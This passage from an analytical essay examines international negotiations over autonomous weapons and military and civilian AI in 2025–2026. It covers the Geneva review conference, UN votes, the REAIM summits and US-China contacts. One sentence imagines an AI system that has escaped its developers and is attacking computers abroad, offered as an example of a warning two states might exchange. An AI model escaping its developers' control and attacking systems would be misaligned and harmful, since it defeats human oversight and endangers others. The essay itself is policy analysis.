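Governments also lack a shared account of whether autonomous weapons are already in use. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes them as already in use in Ukraine, while experts cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* see no evidence yet that anyone is using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Both could be describing the same drones because, as Anews points out, public information often does not show how far a person was involved in an attack. A drone that waits for human approval and one that does not may differ only in their software, which would also make a treaty hard to verify.

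Countries' interests explain much of their positions on limiting autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that countries with the technology are reluctant to accept limits on it, as with nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel all fit that description. Ukraine fits it less well. Although it is fighting a war with drones, Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a report in The Guardian, lists it among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

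The same list includes China, but its support may not require it to give up much. In 2022 it proposed to ban only weapons that met several conditions at once, including that nobody could stop them after launch and that they could learn to exceed human expectations, and few militaries would want such weapons.

### The states in between

Press reports differ on whether two American allies, France and Germany, supported binding rules. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating such rules. Antena 3 lists them, with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among the countries that opposed a new binding law.

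Neither report seems quite right about France. In the September transcript, its delegate said that the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but that France would work for any mandate that all could accept. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* describes France in November as seeking support for a mixture of binding and non-binding rules, which one reporter could interpret as support for a binding treaty and another as opposition. Germany called for a "meaningful instrument" without saying whether it should be binding. Britain, Japan and South Korea did not ask for a binding treaty either. These governments may have changed their positions by November, but in September they were closer to undecided than to supporting or opposing a binding treaty.

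Singapore gave the clearest explanation of why a government might hesitate over binding rules. Its delegate said many people consider such rules the gold standard, but a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build autonomous weapons stayed out. South Korea also wanted all the major states in the process. A government that thinks this way is in something like an assurance game, where it would accept limits if the strongest military powers did. Their refusal therefore matters more than their small number of votes suggests.

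### How Russia used the rules

The conference stalled on its first day, 16 November, when Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers, including campaign groups and the European Union, speak only at the end of the session. According to IBTimes UK, no other state backed the demand.

Russia had explained its complaint in September, at the opening session of the preparatory meeting. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that observers had made far-fetched political accusations against member states and that, under the rules, observers had no automatic right to speak. Russia let that meeting go ahead on condition that observers kept to their specialities. It also asked that observers speak after states, and the chair replied that this had long been the practice.

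Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that Russia's objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings in November. Diplomats then argued for hours overnight about a few words. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president said that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument instead.

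The talks finished shortly before five on Saturday morning. Disputes over procedure had left no time for the conference's other task, reviewing how well the existing protocols are working. The experts will continue their work in 2027 and 2028, and are due to recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take.

Diplomats quoted by Antena 3 said that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates had looked for a compromise. Both governments opposed the same thing, which shows that governments with a shared interest can still bargain differently.

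Russia's reasons for accepting anything are less obvious. In September it had wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion, and a mandate to develop an instrument goes a little further. One likely reason is that Russia has a veto in this forum and would have none in a separate treaty process, such as those that produced the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Russia said in September that taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive, and if the talks had collapsed, supporters of a treaty would have had a better reason to leave. Russia also gave up little, since it can use its veto again in 2028.

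Supporters of a treaty had their own reason to settle, because the experts had completed their mandate and the talks would have had no clear future without a new one. One diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

### Whether majority voting would have helped

In the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, resolutions on autonomous weapons pass easily. The table gives the results of three votes, as reported in the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025) and Hürriyet Daily News. The First Committee handles disarmament and includes every member of the Assembly.

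| Vote | For | Against | States that voted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted another such resolution by 164 votes to 6 (*Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

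Support barely changed although the resolutions became more demanding. In 2023 the committee asked mainly for a report on states' views, and in 2026 it called for negotiations. By 2026 the United States had joined the opponents. It already had a military interest in autonomous weapons before 2025, so the more demanding request or the change of president probably explains its vote better than a change in interests.

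The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty. Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding, so a government can vote for one to please its allies or its public. Only about 100 countries supported binding rules in Geneva. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), 76 had said by September that they were ready to move to negotiations, including 70 members of the weapons convention.

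Under Article 8 of the convention, members can get around the consensus rule if a majority of them calls a conference to negotiate a new protocol. That takes 65 of the 128 members, so the 70 supporters appeared to have enough. Panama suggested exploring this route in September.

They did not take it in November. One difficulty is that the article requires such a conference to adopt a protocol in the same way as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents could argue that they could still veto the final protocol, even though they could not block the start of talks.

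There is also a political difficulty, because a majority could adopt a stronger text but could not make Russia or the United States ratify it. Many supporters seem to care more about including the major powers than about getting a treaty soon. South Africa, for example, wanted a mandate to negotiate but warned against moving the subject to another forum, because the convention's strength is that it brings together states with different interests and capabilities.

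The consensus rule therefore only partly explains the weak result. It let Russia waste days and choose wording. But if the rule had been the only obstacle, the supporters could have started work on their own treaty. Reuters reports that some observers and former officers now want states to consider doing so.

### Summits where nobody has a veto

At the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), each government decides for itself whether to endorse a non-binding document prepared by the hosts. The Netherlands held the first summit in The Hague in 2023. The summits cover more than autonomous weapons, including, for example, software that recommends targets or plans supplies.

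More than 50 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the first document, a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in 2024, more than 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action". In February 2026, 85 countries attended the third summit in A Coruña, Spain, but only 35 endorsed its principles. The number later rose to 40, still without the United States or China.

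Nobody could block the text in A Coruña, so it did not have to satisfy the least willing state. But that state could stay out, and so could 44 others that attended. The principles covered topics such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies even though these were not binding.

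The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries press ahead. This supports the view that conflicting interests are the main obstacle, but self-interest alone would not be a strong reason to refuse a non-binding promise to test weapons properly. An army gives up very little by making such a promise, and a weapon that fails would not help it compete.

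Politics between allies may explain some of the refusals. Delegates told reporters that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly. If so, these governments had no particular objection to the principles and refused for reasons that had little to do with AI.

Votes in the General Assembly also suggest that states are more willing to talk than to make commitments. In December 2025, two months before the summit in A Coruña, 167 states voted for a resolution on military AI and only five voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolution's main practical effect was to arrange informal discussions in Geneva, yet the United States and Russia both voted against it.

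### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two strongest AI powers, have agreed with each other on a few things they would not accept in larger groups. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. They have also reportedly reached an oral understanding that people should stay involved in military decisions. Antena 3 reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed human control of autonomous weapons in the same week that American diplomats at the Geneva conference declined to accept a binding treaty.

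The two governments could agree on a channel without having similar values or agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Even a government that expects few incidents can see that a telephone line would be useful during one. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, when they both saw the danger of an accidental nuclear war but disagreed on most other issues.

Whether a channel between two states can prevent a race depends on how likely they think a race is to cause catastrophe. In the example of State A and State B, if both put that chance at 20 percent, each should hold back as long as it thinks the other is at least 31 percent likely to do so. Suppose State A thinks State B is 50 percent likely to hold back, then hears a rumour of a secret project and lowers its estimate to 20 percent. State A will now race unless something changes its mind. A call that cleared up the rumour could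 prevent a race that neither side wanted. If both states put the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent, a call would make no difference, because each would race whatever it believed about the other.

Even in the better case, State A would have reason to doubt State B's reassurance. If State B were racing, it would gain from State A's restraint, so it would offer the same reassurance. Words alone are more believable when both sides would suffer from a misunderstanding, as when one state warns the other that an AI system has escaped its developers and is attacking computers abroad. The channel could be valuable for such warnings, but it would be much less useful for proving that a company had slowed down.

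The understanding on military decisions has a precedent. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Yet in December 2025, all three voted against a General Assembly resolution that demanded human control over the command and communication systems of nuclear weapons. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

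These votes may be consistent with support for human control over the decision to fire. The resolution also covered communication systems, and it described human control as a measure to keep until the world had eliminated nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers do not want others to set the terms for eliminating them. But the case shows that governments can agree on the central principle and still refuse to let others decide how it is worded.

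An oral understanding avoids that problem because each side can describe it in its own way. For the same reason, it may not survive a dispute. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or that an officer switches on a system that then chooses hundreds of targets. If the two governments understand the word differently, they may find out only after one does something the other thought it had promised not to do.

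Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave an account of the contacts with China in November. He has also led American trade talks with Beijing, which could make it easier to trade a concession on AI for one on tariffs or minerals. Linking issues this way can produce a bargain where none exists on AI alone, but it could also put the AI dialogue at risk whenever the two countries quarrel about trade. An earlier dialogue, which began in Geneva in May 2024, did not lead to regular meetings.

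### Civilian summits and the United Nations

Talks about civilian AI have produced many declarations but no binding limits. At Bletchley Park in 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and promised research and further meetings. At the Seoul summit the next year, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not say enough about national security. Revising the statement to satisfy one country could have made it less acceptable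 to the other.

The United States soon turned its position into a general rule. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, told the United Nations that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. He repeated the point at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where he argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future under bureaucracies. This position is partly a forecast about what regulation would do and partly a value, since someone can object to foreign control whatever its results. It also suits the interests of the United States, which has the most to lose from common limits. More than 80 countries, including the United States, then endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The United States could do so in the same week that it rejected global governance because the declaration imposed no rules on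 the countries that endorsed it.

The UN General Assembly decided without a vote in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach. Governments held the first dialogue in Geneva in July.

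The panel is the closest thing in AI to the bodies that reviewed the evidence on ozone, and like them it could reduce disagreements in belief. But the American government supported the ozone panels. A majority vote can create a panel without ensuring that outvoted governments believe its findings. If Washington treats the AI panel as illegitimate, the panel's findings may bring other governments closer together without narrowing the most important gap.

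### Stated grounds and real ones

Governments rarely admit in these talks that they oppose a rule because they would lose an advantage. They say that existing law is enough, that a treaty is premature, or that the forum is wrong. These statements may be sincere, but a government acting only from interest would say the same, so counting the arguments made in Geneva would overstate the role of beliefs. The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues has the same weakness.

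A better test is whether a government's position changes when others meet its objection. In November 2026 the United States argued that non-binding rules were preferable because governments could adopt them quickly, but nine months earlier it had declined to endorse the non-binding principles in A Coruña. The two texts differ, and it may have disliked particular passages in the earlier one, but its conduct suggests that legal force was not its only concern. Russia also maintained its complaint about observers after the chair had answered it. In September the chair told Russia that states already spoke first, but in November Russia blocked the agenda over the order of speakers.

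The test can also count against the view that the United States acted purely out of self-interest. American officials helped to agree the experts' report, which they could have blocked, and the American delegate in September made detailed suggestions for further work, including specialist subgroups and information exchanges on how states apply the law. A government that wanted only to waste time would have had less reason to do this, although long technical discussions also delay a treaty.

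The table compares the talks. Its second column gives the disagreement that seems to have mattered most, which is partly a judgement about motives.

| Talks | Main disagreement | Decision rule | Commitment | View it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' report on autonomous weapons, September 2026 | Need for new law, which the experts left open | Consensus | Agreed elements, not binding | Good rules and bargains can overcome disagreement |
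| Review conference, November 2026 | Interests, with some conflict over values | Consensus | Two years' work on an instrument of undecided legal force | Conflicting interests are the main obstacle |
| First Committee resolution, October 2026 | The same | Majority vote | Call for negotiations, not binding | Conflicting interests are the main obstacle |
| Military AI summits | Interests, and trust between allies | Each state chooses | Principles, not binding | Conflicting interests are the main obstacle, in part |
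| United States and China, 2026 | Interests | Both must agree | Dialogue, incident channel and oral understanding | Good rules and bargains can overcome disagreement, for narrow aims |
| Civilian AI summits | Beliefs and values about regulation, and interests | Each state chooses | Declarations, not binding | None clearly, because signing costs so little |
| UN panel and dialogue | Values about national control, and interests | Majority vote on the panel's members | Scientific advice and yearly talks | Differing beliefs and values are an obstacle, in part |

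In these talks, governments agreed on definitions, principles and ways to communicate without first agreeing on values or the size of the danger. But none of the talks has yet produced a binding limit on AI, so they cannot show whether governments could accept one without first agreeing about the danger.
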